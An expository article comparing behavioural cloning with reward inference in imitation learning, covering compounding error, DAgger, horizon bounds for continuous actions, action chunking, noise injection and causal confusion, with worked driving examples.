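# Imitation learning versus reward learning: generalising to new situations and different bodies

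## What does each method learn, and why prefer the reward?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of a person or machine that can already do it, such as a person driving a car, a surgeon steering a robot arm, or another robot walking. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing rules for it. The person or system in the recording is the *demonstrator* (often called the "expert" in the literature), and the system that learns is the *learner*.

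A learner can use the recordings in two ways. It can copy what the demonstrator did in each situation, which researchers call *behavioural cloning*. Or it can estimate what the demonstrator was after, in the form of a numerical score called a *reward function*, and then work out its own actions from that score. The usual name for estimating the score is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL; *reward inference* is a plainer one. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count both as imitation learning, so the contrast that matters is between cloning and reward inference. (*Reward learning* is a wider family again. It includes methods that learn a reward from people's ratings and comparisons as well as from demonstrations.)

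### A drive to the shop

Suppose a woman drives to the same shop every morning. The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, its speed and whether a barrier blocks the road. The *actions* are what she can do, such as turning, braking or carrying on. The *dynamics*, written $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

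The reward function $R(s,a)$ scores states, or states and actions. The *return* is the total score over a trip,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in this field. *Reinforcement learning* is the search, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return.

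Suppose the driver loses one point for every minute on the road, with no discounting. From the junction near her house, the main road takes five minutes and the back lane takes seven. Their returns are −5 and −7, so the main road is better.

Behavioural cloning needs none of this apparatus except the states and the actions. It treats the recordings as a list $D$ of state-action pairs and fits a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ by ordinary supervised learning. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual loss:

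$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Each term is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action that the demonstrator took, so minimising the loss makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the recordings cover twenty mornings, and the driver took the main road on eighteen and the lane on two. If $p$ is the policy's probability of taking the main road, the junction contributes $-18\log p - 2\log(1-p)$ to the loss, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The clone therefore reproduces the driver's habits, including the two unusual mornings, but does not learn the purpose of the trips.

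If the driver never met a closure, that sum has no term for a barrier across the main road, so the loss is the same whatever the policy would do there. A neural network will still output an action at the barrier by interpolating from the states in the data, but training doesn't check whether that action is sensible. *Action Advising* calls plain cloning unreliable as a task policy because the agent often reaches states that the dataset lacks, acts poorly in them, and drifts further from the data.

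Reward inference turns the problem round. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it this way: take a Markov decision process with the reward removed, add a set of recorded trajectories, and find the reward that best explains them. A reward "explains" behaviour when the behaviour is good by its lights, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made that exact in 2000. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article from 2018, sets out their result for a finite number of states. Label the demonstrator's action in every state $a_1$. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

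$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ lists the reward of each state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state if one keeps acting as the demonstrator does. The inequality means that switching to another action would not lead, on average, to a better next state from any state. Checking it requires the transition probabilities, which appear in every factor except $R$. Many rewards satisfy the inequality, including a reward of zero everywhere, so behaviour alone does not determine the demonstrator's reward.

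Once the learner has estimated the reward, it computes a policy for it. If the environment later changes, the learner can keep the reward and compute a new policy, a step called *re-optimisation*.

Suppose the council closes the main road three minutes past the junction, and the clone happens to turn round whenever it reaches the barrier. Its policy depends only on the state, so each time it is at the junction it takes the main road with probability 0.9. On average it makes nine futile six-minute trips before it chooses the lane, and it reaches the shop after 61 minutes. A learner with the reward "minus one per minute" and a model of the dynamics that includes the closure takes the lane immediately and arrives in seven minutes. The example favours this second learner by giving it the right reward and a correct model, both of which take work to obtain.

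### Where the preference for rewards came from

Control theorists were the first to study the inverse problem, which Osa and colleagues trace, under the name "inverse optimal control", to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. They credit the term "behavioural cloning" to Bain and Sammut in 1996, though the practice is older. Copying already worked by the time researchers made the case for learning rewards. In 1988 the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University trained a network with a single hidden layer of five units to map camera images to driving actions, and Osa and colleagues report that the system drove itself across North America.

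Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed reward inference as a problem for machine learning. Arora and Doshi report his argument that a reward is inherently easier to transfer than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions take effect, leaves the reward valid but is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise the policy.

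Two years later Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to help a learner acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). A lot of later work starts from this claim. Teaching slides from McGill University (2024) list it under "presupposition", which seems right because whether it is true depends on the task.

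Osa and colleagues advise choosing whichever method describes the behaviour more succinctly, which depends on the task. For a four-legged robot choosing footholds, the reward is more succinct, since one rule for which places are stable to stand on covers terrain that the robot has never crossed. For many manipulation tasks, the reverse is true. Engineers struggle to say which features of the scene the reward should depend on, while the recorded movements are often easy enough to model, so inferring a reward only adds work.

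Another common argument for reward inference, made by Abbeel and Ng in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), is that people find it hard to write down a reward for driving, because they would have to fix the exact trade-offs between everything a driver cares about. This is a good reason to learn from demonstrations, but it does not favour reward inference over cloning, which doesn't require anyone to write down a reward either.

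### Two separate claims

What remains of the case against copying is "robust" and "transferable", and two different claims sit inside those words.

One concerns situations. Demonstrations never cover everything (Osa and colleagues note that full coverage usually costs too much time and money), and a clone has no guidance outside them, whereas a learner with the reward can work out what to do. This claim has a hidden premise. A reward stored as a table with one entry per state would be just as blank about a new state as a cloned policy is. Arora and Doshi acknowledge as much when they write that the learned reward would need extending to any new states. The reward helps only if it depends on features that carry over, for instance as a weighted sum

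$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where each $\phi$ measures something like minutes elapsed or the slope of the ground. A learner can measure minutes on a road that it has never driven. If the features are the wrong ones, the reward will generalise as badly as the policy, perhaps worse.

The available results suggest that learning a reward instead of a policy does not by itself ensure generalisation to new environments. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that a cloned policy can behave meaninglessly when moved to a new environment. It also finds that planning there with an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the demonstrations produces behaviour that bears little relation to the demonstrator's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally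 that, for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, a reward learned under one set of dynamics has no guarantee of working under another.

The other claim is that a reward lets a learner choose the best of the actions available to it, even when these differ from the demonstrator's. Copying may be impossible or wasteful if the learner lacks some of the demonstrator's actions or has extra ones. Osa and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that may be unable to perform a movement captured from a person. The difference is even greater between people and software, because a program will never be in a position to do most of what people do in videos and history books. Even when the task is nominally the same, as it is for a 1930s driver and a self-driving car, it is hard to turn the driver's policy into something useful for the car.

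Cloning fails in different ways when the learner lacks some of the demonstrator's actions and when it has extra ones. If the learner is a slow delivery cart that may not use the main road, the clone puts 90% of its probability at the junction on an action the cart cannot take, and the cloning loss does not specify where that probability should go instead. If the learner is a cargo bike that can also take a four-minute footpath, copying still gets it to the shop, but it will almost never take the footpath, because training moves probability towards recorded actions and no car ever took that route. A learner that re-optimises the reward "minus one per minute" finds the footpath as soon as its dynamics include it.

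A learner's situation and body can differ from the demonstrator's independently. For example, a road may be closed to a learner with the demonstrator's exact body, or unchanged for a learner with a very different one. Evidence that inferred rewards generalise to new starting points is therefore not evidence that they generalise to new bodies.

### Where unfamiliar situations come from

"A situation absent from the demonstrations" covers three cases that people often confuse. All three are forms of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

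The learner's own errors are enough to cause it. On the same road and in the same car, the clone steers slightly wide, reaches a position the driver never occupied, and copies less accurately from there. The growth of such errors is called *compounding error*. In the notation above, $T$ and the action set stay the same, and only the states the learner visits differ.

The world can also change, for example when the council closes the road, ice forms, or the trip starts from somewhere else. Whether a closure counts as a new state or as new dynamics depends only on how the state is defined. If the state includes the barrier, the learner reaches a state it has no data for. If it doesn't, the familiar action "carry on" now has a different result.

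The learner's body can also change. *Embodiment*, in the broad sense used in this field, includes the learner's sensors, its available actions and the effects of those actions (the dynamics), and a new body can change all three at once. Differences in sensors are easy to forget. Osa and colleagues describe a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle has gone.

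These problems are worth separating because new demonstrations fix them to different degrees. Demonstrations could in principle fully correct the learner's own errors without any need for a reward, since the demonstrator can show how to steer back to the middle of the lane. After a change in the world, she can still help if someone notices the change and asks her to drive again. When the body differs, she may have nothing to show, because she can't use a car to demonstrate how a cargo bike should take the footpath. She could operate the bike by remote control, but she would then be using the learner's body, which largely removes the mismatch. So the case for inferring a reward should be weakest for the learner's own errors and strongest for a changed body, if the inference works.

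### What each method needs

Cloning needs only demonstrations with the actions recorded, and the learner never has to interact with the environment during training. But Osa and colleagues note that with only a sequence of images, and no measurements of how the demonstrator moved, it is unclear how to apply cloning, though one can still try to infer the goal.

Besides demonstrations, reward inference needs two other things. The first is some access to the dynamics. In the classical form that Arora and Doshi describe, the learner starts with the full list of states and actions and knows all the transition probabilities. Later methods drop the explicit model and let the learner try out policies instead, which in practice requires a simulator or a robot that can fail safely. Osa and colleagues describe one such method, by Boularias and colleagues (2011), applied to the game of catching a ball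 in a cup. A person demonstrated the movement 17 times in front of motion-capture cameras, and the learner then succeeded in robot simulations. Practising on real hardware is harder, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the exploration reinforcement learning requires can be costly or unsafe.

The second is an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three that most algorithms use. *Optimality* means she always takes a best action. *Boltzmann rationality* means she is more likely to take better actions, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ and acting well from then on, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions. *Causal entropy maximisation*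 means, roughly, that she acts as randomly as she can while still achieving the results she does.

The inferred reward depends on how rational we assume the driver is. She took the main road on eighteen mornings and the lane on two. If she is optimal and every morning presented the same state, the two routes must be worth exactly the same to her. If she is Boltzmann-rational, odds of nine to one imply that $\beta$ times the difference in value is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the main road is worth 2.2 minutes more to her, which is close to the true difference of two minutes; with $\beta = 0.5$, it is worth 4.4 minutes more. All three estimates come from the same recordings. A cloner doesn't need an assumption about her rationality and would give the main road a probability of 0.9 in every case. If the two mornings in the lane were mistakes, it would copy those too.

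These extra inputs make the methods harder to compare. *BC-IRL* (2023) tests them on tasks where the starting states and goals vary more widely than in training, and finds that transferring the reward typically works better than transferring the policy. However, the transferred rewards were used to train new policies from scratch in the new setting, while the transferred policies got no further training. The extra training may therefore explain some of the advantage. But a cloned policy could not have used that training by itself, because it has no score to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

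## How do small copying errors lead to unseen situations?

Dean Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes an initial version of Carnegie Mellon University's road-following network of the same name. The network had 29 hidden units and learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads at many positions and angles. It then steered a converted van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted later versions to learn on real roads while a person drove, but he foresaw that because people drive down the middle of the road, recordings of them would contain no examples of how to get back there after a mistake.

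*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training a network to steer a van using made-up examples of steering errors and how to correct them. From every camera image, software produced 14 more in which the van appeared to be off-centre or pointing the wrong way, by shifting the view up to 1.25 metres sideways and rotating it up to six degrees. It paired each new image with a steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming at. Training took about five minutes, with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive that road, including parts not used in training, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

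Pomerleau calculated the corrections for those extra images from a simple model of how steering moves a van, rather than taking them from the driver. This early success of copying therefore relied on some knowledge of the dynamics.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a clone trained on a person's laps in a racing video game called Super Tux Kart. The clone learned to map screenshots to steering angles, but it failed three or four times per lap. These failures did not have the usual causes. The clone's simple linear rule was adequate for predicting the driver's steering, and the clone was not overfitting, since its error on images held back from training was close to its error on the training images. More recordings did not fix the problem.

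The held-back images all came from the driver's own laps, so they tested the clone only in places where the driver had been. This test could not detect the compounding error that carried the car to the edge of the road, where the clone had almost no training examples.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how much damage small copying errors can do. The damage is the number of steps the clone spends off course. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps in the task (often written $T$), and let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate per step, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits.

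Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The chance that the first error falls on any particular step is therefore at most $\epsilon$. After that error, $\epsilon$ guarantees nothing, because it describes states the clone has now left. In the worst case the clone stays off course until the end, so a first error at step $t$ costs $H-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

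$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

This assumes the same error rate at every step. If the errors cluster near the start, the total can approach $\epsilon H^2$. Either way, the worst-case total grows with the square of the horizon, whereas we would expect $\epsilon H$ from ordinary supervised learning.

If a clone errs with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ at each step and never recovers from its first error, it is off course at step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$. Summing these probabilities gives an average of about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step trip and about 18.8 in a 200-step trip. A clone that recovers at once would average 0.1 and 0.2. Both clones would score 99.9% on held-back recordings, so the standard test can't be used to distinguish them.

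Most tasks lie between these extremes. Bagnell notes that the relevant $H$ is how long one mistake can propagate, not the number of decisions. If the clone typically gets back on course after ten steps, it loses about one step in a trip of 100 and two in a trip of 200. This loss is ten times what it would be with instant recovery, but it still grows linearly with the length of the trip.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

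One remedy from Ross and Bagnell is to train a separate policy for each step of the task. The demonstrator drives the first step, and the learner fits a policy to the demonstrator's actions. That policy then drives the first step while the demonstrator takes over for the second, and so on. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will meet in use, and a later policy can learn from the demonstrator how to recover from an earlier one's errors. This reduces the error to about $\epsilon H$, but a long drive would need thousands of policies.

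Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon found a more practical version, which they called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. Fit a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary cloning.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of those states. Record her answers without carrying them out.
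4. Add the new state-action pairs to all the old ones, fit a new policy to the whole set, and return to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator's job as saying whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead. Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the learner from losing what it learned in them. The demonstrator can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, as long as her average share of the actions goes to zero over many rounds.

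DAgger trains the policy on states that the learner itself reaches, so $\epsilon$ can now stand for the error rate in *those* states. To see why the total cost becomes linear, imagine that the learner drives the first $t$ steps of a trip and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes only one action, and that action is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. Suppose the demonstrator can recover from any single wrong action at a cost of at most $u$ steps. Moving the handover from the very start to the very end takes $H$ such changes, so the learner's total extra cost is at most

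$$u\,\epsilon\,H.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, that is half a step in a trip of 100 steps and one step in a trip of 200. The argument holds only if the car can recover from a mistake. If one wrong action sends it off a cliff, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left in the trip, and the bound is quadratic again no matter how many questions the demonstrator answers.

In Super Tux Kart, Bagnell reports, DAgger quickly got the failures down to nearly zero per lap using the same number of labelled examples as the clone that kept failing. Another group of experiments used it to fly a small aircraft between trees in a dense forest, with nearly the success of a human pilot. The remaining crashes mostly had a different cause. The aircraft would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one, because the policy had no memory. (Learners that cannot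 reproduce what the demonstrator does are a separate problem, and more questions do not solve it.)

DAgger's formal guarantee requires a training method with the *no-regret* property, which means that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Bagnell states that either the supervised problem becomes too hard for the learner to get its error below $\epsilon$, or some policy produced during training makes only about $\epsilon H$ mistakes over the task. That policy may not be the last one, although people often use the last in practice.

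DAgger needs a demonstrator who stays available during training, and someone has to let an unreliable policy drive. It also treats every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad. Bagnell describes a variant in which the demonstrator's data include an estimate of *cost-to-go*, roughly how hard it would be for her to recover after a given action. The learner can then accept harmless differences and concentrate on avoiding dangerous ones. This variant uses some information about the goal, but basic DAgger fixes compounding errors without any reward.

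### When plain cloning avoids the penalty

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss introduced earlier, $-\sum\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, can, under some conditions, avoid any penalty for a longer horizon. This revised a common view, held for over a decade, that the quadratic bound was the reason plain cloning couldn't handle long tasks. The logarithmic loss is the usual choice when actions come from a finite list, such as words or chess moves.

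Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner must choose one of $N$ deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's. A policy that disagrees with even one recorded action gives that action zero probability, so its log loss is infinite and training eliminates it. A policy is "bad" if it departs from the demonstrator's behaviour at some point on more than a fraction $\delta$ of trips. The chance that a given bad policy survives $n$ recorded trips is at most $(1-\delta)^n \le e^{-n\delta}$, so the chance that any bad policy survives is at most $Ne^{-n\delta}$.

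With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recorded trips, setting $\delta = 0.017$ makes that chance about 4%. So we can be 95% confident that the clone departs from the demonstrator on no more than 1.7% of trips. This limit is the same whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000, because the calculation doesn't use the number of steps.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds $\epsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer trip contains more recorded decisions, so the same number of trips determines the policy more precisely, which lowers $\epsilon$.

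In the simple case, if going off course adds at most a fixed amount $B$ to the loss, the expected loss is at most $B\delta$, whatever the horizon $H$. If every step off course adds another point, the expected loss can reach $\delta H$, which grows linearly with the horizon. The result also requires that the set of candidate policies not become much richer as the task gets longer. If the learner used an unrelated policy for each step, $N$ would grow exponentially with $H$, and keeping $\delta$ small would again take more demonstrations. Finally, some candidate must match the demonstrator exactly. The linear rule in Super Tux Kart probably didn't, which may be part of why extra recordings didn't help there.

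Requiring an exact match is reasonable when the action is a word, but not when it is a steering angle. A clone that turns the wheel 3.2001 degrees when the driver turned it 3.2 has not matched her. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a learner that estimates a gently varying function from $n$ noise-free samples. Its estimates come within about $1/n$ of the truth, but its expected rate of exact mismatches is still 100%, so a bound that counts mismatches is uninformative. Whether the tiny differences grow or fade matters more, and neither of the earlier analyses addresses it.

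### Why continuous actions can be much worse

Simchowitz and colleagues made the problem as easy as they reasonably could. The demonstrator is deterministic, and her actions vary smoothly with the state. The system is *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of a nudge to the state or action shrinks exponentially over time. This holds both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. One would expect a small copying error to fade in such a system.

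They prove that it need not. There are tasks of this kind in which the learner can achieve a small average error $\epsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's states, but any "simple" policy that it learns from the recordings can have an error in use of at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where the ceiling $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. A simple policy here is one whose average action varies smoothly with the current state, and whose randomness, if it has any, doesn't depend on that state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

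The proof centres on two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each system has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the controller can push on either. With one choice of numbers, the next value of $x$ is $1.2x + 0.3y$ plus the push in system A, and $-0.95x + 0.3y$ plus the push in system B. In the recordings, $x$ starts at zero and the demonstrator keeps it there by pushing it by $-0.3y$ in both systems. Since $y$ also shrinks at the same rate in both, the two systems produce the same recordings.

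Now suppose a small error makes $x$ slightly different from zero. The learner has copied the push of $-0.3y$, but it also needs some correction $kx$, and no recording contains any information about $k$. The size of $x$ after each step, as a multiple of its previous size, depends on the choice:

| Learner's correction $k$ | Multiplier in system A | Multiplier in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (right for A) | 0 | 2.15 |
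| −0.125 (best compromise) | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| 0 (no correction) | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 (right for B) | 2.15 | 0 |

Every row has a multiplier above 1 in at least one system, so for any fixed $k$ the error grows exponentially in one system or both. Even with the best compromise, it grows by 7.5% per step in both.

The odd thing is that doing nothing at all would be safe. Left alone, system A is stable because changes in $y$ pull $x$ back towards zero. The copied push of $-0.3y$ cancels exactly that connection. (The full proof also adds a region where the demonstrator's action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate, and this is where the small error in $x$ comes from.)

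In simulations of such a system, the clone performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-back demonstrations fell. So the test that failed to detect the problem in Super Tux Kart can even show improvement while the clone is getting worse. Random pushes did worse than the clone at first, but their errors did not build up, and they ended up beating all the learned policies in that comparison.

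If the system may be unstable when left alone, the factor is even larger, at $2^H$ (about a million after 20 steps), until the error reaches its ceiling. This holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, even if its policy is random or has memory, as long as the system has enough dimensions.

These theorems prove that a stable system and a low error on the demonstrations are not always enough. They concern the hardest tasks in a family, so they do not show that most robot tasks have this problem.

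### What gets around the exponential bound

The table assumes that the learner uses the same $k$ at every step. If it instead alternates between −1.2 and 0.95, it removes the error within two steps in either system, without having to find out which one it is in. In system A the first push removes the error. In system B the first push makes the error 2.15 times larger and the second removes it.

A policy that picks one of those two corrections at random each time also does well on average. It has an even chance of removing the error at every step, so after ten steps only about one run in 1,000 still has any error. In that run, though, the error is about 2,000 times its original size. The size of the random push depends on the state $x$, so the policy is not "simple". Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this kind of randomness may partly explain the success of *diffusion policies*, which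 generate actions by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. The usual explanation is that such policies can represent several ways of doing a task, but in the researchers' simulations a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning even though the demonstrator had only one way of doing it. However, they also prove that a broad class of smooth random policies still does worse in use than on the demonstrations, by an amount that more data doesn't fully remove.

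Better data can help more reliably. If the demonstrator's states are *well spread*, which roughly means that they cover a region around her usual path and not just the path itself, then plain cloning with a smooth policy is enough to keep the error growing at most in proportion to the horizon, as long as the demonstrator keeps the system stable. In the two-system example, a few recordings with $x$ away from zero would have been enough to identify the right $k$.

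If the system's dynamics are known, the learner can also avoid the bound by choosing only among policies that keep the system stable.

### Would inferring the reward help?

Inferring a reward does not by itself avoid the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues. The bound applies to the learned policy regardless of how it was trained, provided that the learner has no further contact with the environment. It therefore covers cloning, reward inference and adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In the proof, the cost function is the same for every system in the family, so even a learner that already knew the true cost would face the same bound. It would know that $x$ should stay near zero, but not which way to push to keep it there.

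This result does not apply to classical reward inference, because it assumes known transition probabilities, or to many later versions, because they practise in the environment. The advantage comes from the model or the practice rather than from inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning with an accurate model could also reject policies that would make the system unstable, and ALVINN's shifted images are a modest version of the same idea.

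A learner that infers a reward and plans far ahead with an imperfect learned model can also run into compounding error in its plans. Osa and colleagues point out that errors in multi-step prediction cascade because each prediction becomes the input to the next. They describe a method called Data as Demonstrator, which treats this as an imitation problem and fixes it with a DAgger-like loop.

For the learner's own errors, then, the choice between copying actions and inferring a reward matters less than whether the learner gets interaction, a good model or more informative demonstrations. (A clone can also go wrong in familiar-looking states by relying on misleading cues, which is a different failure.)

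### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Two simple changes to cloning have worked well in robotics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when each one prevents errors from growing exponentially.

*Action chunking* means that the policy observes the state once, outputs the next several actions, and carries them out without checking the state again. Control engineers normally want more feedback, but in the two-system example feedback causes the problem, because the learner responds to every small error with a push that may be wrong. If the system is stable when left alone, chunking gives the error time to fade before the learner responds again.

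Suppose each fresh decision can make an error up to ten times larger, and the system shrinks errors by 10% per step. After 22 steps an error has fallen to about a tenth of its size, so a slightly longer chunk is enough to keep it from growing overall. If each decision could make the error 100 times larger, the chunk would need to be about 44 steps long. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, which is why short chunks are often enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that beyond this length, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. They assume that the system is stable and that the policy would keep some model of the system stable, though the model doesn't have to be accurate.

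The experiment used "tool hang", a difficult simulated robot-arm task from the robomimic benchmark, with 100 demonstrations supplied by a pre-trained policy. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions before replanning raised the success rate sharply. Training a network to predict further ahead also helped, but much less if the robot still replanned after every action. The learner had access to the full state and the demonstrator was deterministic, so neither hidden information nor a mixture of strategies can explain the gain.

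Chunking suits the robot arm because the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the combined system stable. Performance collapsed when the researchers used chunking on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such controller.

For systems like that, Zhang and colleagues recommend *noise injection*, which changes the demonstrations instead of the policy. The software adds random noise to each of the demonstrator's actions before carrying it out, which pushes the system slightly off course. The software records the action the demonstrator intended. The learner therefore gets examples of recovery, much as ALVINN did, but the demonstrator supplies the corrections, so no one has to calculate them.

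The noise can be simple. A clone's errors enter the system through its actions, so adding noise to the actions pushes the state in the same directions as those errors. It pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most guidance where it needs it most.

When noise is added to the demonstrator's actions, the learner should copy the actions the demonstrator intended. In one HalfCheetah test, the noise changed each of the six action values by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cloning the intended actions improved performance, but a learner that cloned the noisy actions performed disastrously. Some runs should also have no noise, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, and a learner that trains only on noisy runs can miss the path it should follow. Assuming smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can keep the system stable,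 Zhang and colleagues prove that with half the runs noisy and half clean, the squared error grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even when the system is unstable by itself. This doesn't conflict with the $2^H$ result, which applies to recordings of the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour.

On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy data collection performed about as well as DAgger and a related method called DART, which use several rounds and adapt to the learner's mistakes. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because a bad early policy led DAgger to collect data in unhelpful states. So the learner can get much of the benefit of DAgger without acting during training. However, the demonstrators were trained policies, and stumbling in simulation does no harm. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be a bad idea for highly dexterous robots, and they leave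 open how much repeated interaction would add once the demonstrations include some noise.

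## Why can a good copy rely on the wrong cues?

A clone can fail even in a task where small errors would fade. Training favours any input that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not it caused that action. A policy can therefore match the recordings almost perfectly by using a cue that stops working once the policy is in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) called this "causal misidentification", though later papers tend to call it "causal confusion".

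### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model is trained to copy the driver from images of the road and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

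Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments and includes ten stops. At each stop, the driver brakes for ten moments because someone is crossing. Each image includes a brake light that shows whether the brake was on a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only at the first moment of each stop, when the light is still off, and at the first moment after it, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. A rule that looks for pedestrians but is wrong on 3% of the images would score 97%, so a test on held-back recordings would favour the rule that uses the light.

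When the clone starts driving on its own, the brake light is off, so the clone never brakes and the light never comes on. If something else pressed the brake once, the clone would never release it.

The light also weakens the training signal for everything else. Without it, the network would have to predict all 100 moments of braking from what is on the road. The light leaves only 20 to predict that way, so the test loss falls, and training does much less to teach the network what a pedestrian looks like.

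### Extra inputs, worse performance

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small number on the screen showed the previous action. The comparison clones had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but had no usable record of the previous action.

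All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. But when they were put to use, the clones with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

Those cues were planted, but a car's own recent path, a natural input for a driving policy, has a similar effect. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out driving data better than one without it. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot for both policies.

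### Finding the causes by intervention

If the input consists of $n$ separate variables, each of which either is or isn't a cause of the demonstrator's actions, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. For the 30 variables that de Haan and colleagues used to represent a Pong screen, that is over a billion. Their method avoids training a policy for each set:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the variables each time, and tell the network which ones are hidden. It then contains a policy for every subset.
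2. Choose a subset, let its policy act for one episode, and record the total score.
3. Fit a linear model that estimates how much each variable adds to the score when the policy can see it.
4. Choose later subsets that favour the helpful variables, and repeat.

If no score is available, the learner can look for states where policies that use different subsets of the cues disagree most, and ask the demonstrator what she would do there. In the brake light example, one such state has a pedestrian ahead and the light off. She would brake, which is evidence against every policy that brakes only when the light is on.

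On MountainCar and Hopper, trying out policies and using their scores to choose among them picked the right variables. After tens of episodes, this method scored close to a clone without the false cue. DAgger, which asks the demonstrator about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of answers to do well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Trying out policies also worked on the Atari games, but questioning the demonstrator did not.

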